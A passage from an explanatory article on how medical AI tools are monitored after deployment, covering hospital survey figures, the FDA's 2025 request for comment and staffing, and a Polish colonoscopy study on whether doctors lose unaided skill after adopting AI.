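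Surveys suggest that most US hospitals that use predictive models do some checking of them. In 2023, 61% of hospitals using such models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. ASTP (2025), the federal health technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% had checked it for bias and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after introducing it.

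These figures overstate how thoroughly hospitals monitor their tools. Fewer hospitals did these checks for all or most of their models, so a hospital could count towards the 79% while leaving most of its tools unchecked. The figures are also self-reported, and a glance at the number of alerts could count as monitoring.

### The FDA's request for comment

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It wanted to know which measures people already use, where the data come from, what should trigger a closer look, and how clinicians' use of a tool affects its results. The comment period closed on December 1. The request was not a proposal and placed no new duties on companies or hospitals.

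The agency had still not settled the matter a year later. The draft of its general guidance on AI devices covers monitoring, but the guidance was still unfinished in October 2026. Babic and colleagues have proposed a more specific system, in which companies would report every three months on changes to their training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. These reports would have helped with a change like the one in Scotland only if Mia's maker had known about the machines' updates.

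The FDA would also need staff to read such reports. Reuters found that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the FDA's main testing units had left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department said it was still recruiting and that it held AI devices to the same standards as other products.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

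Monitoring the software alone would not show whether clinicians become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues examined this in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, comparing colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for detecting polyps. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it.

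| | Colonoscopies | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, examination without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, examination with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software's help may become less attentive without it.

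Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, offered another explanation. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The last row of the table gives his explanation some support. Examinations with AI also found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than those before AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. A loss of unaided skill would not by itself explain lower detection with AI, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, though their habits of attention might change faster.

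If the effect is real, it could also lead randomized trials to overstate the software's benefit. In many colonoscopy trials, the same doctors examine some patients with AI and others without it, and using AI may make them less careful in the examinations without it. In the Polish data, the detection rate with AI was about three percentage points higher than the rate without it in the same period, but about three points lower than the rate before the software was introduced. A centre could look for this effect by recording each doctor's detection rate before installing the software, then scheduling occasional days without it.
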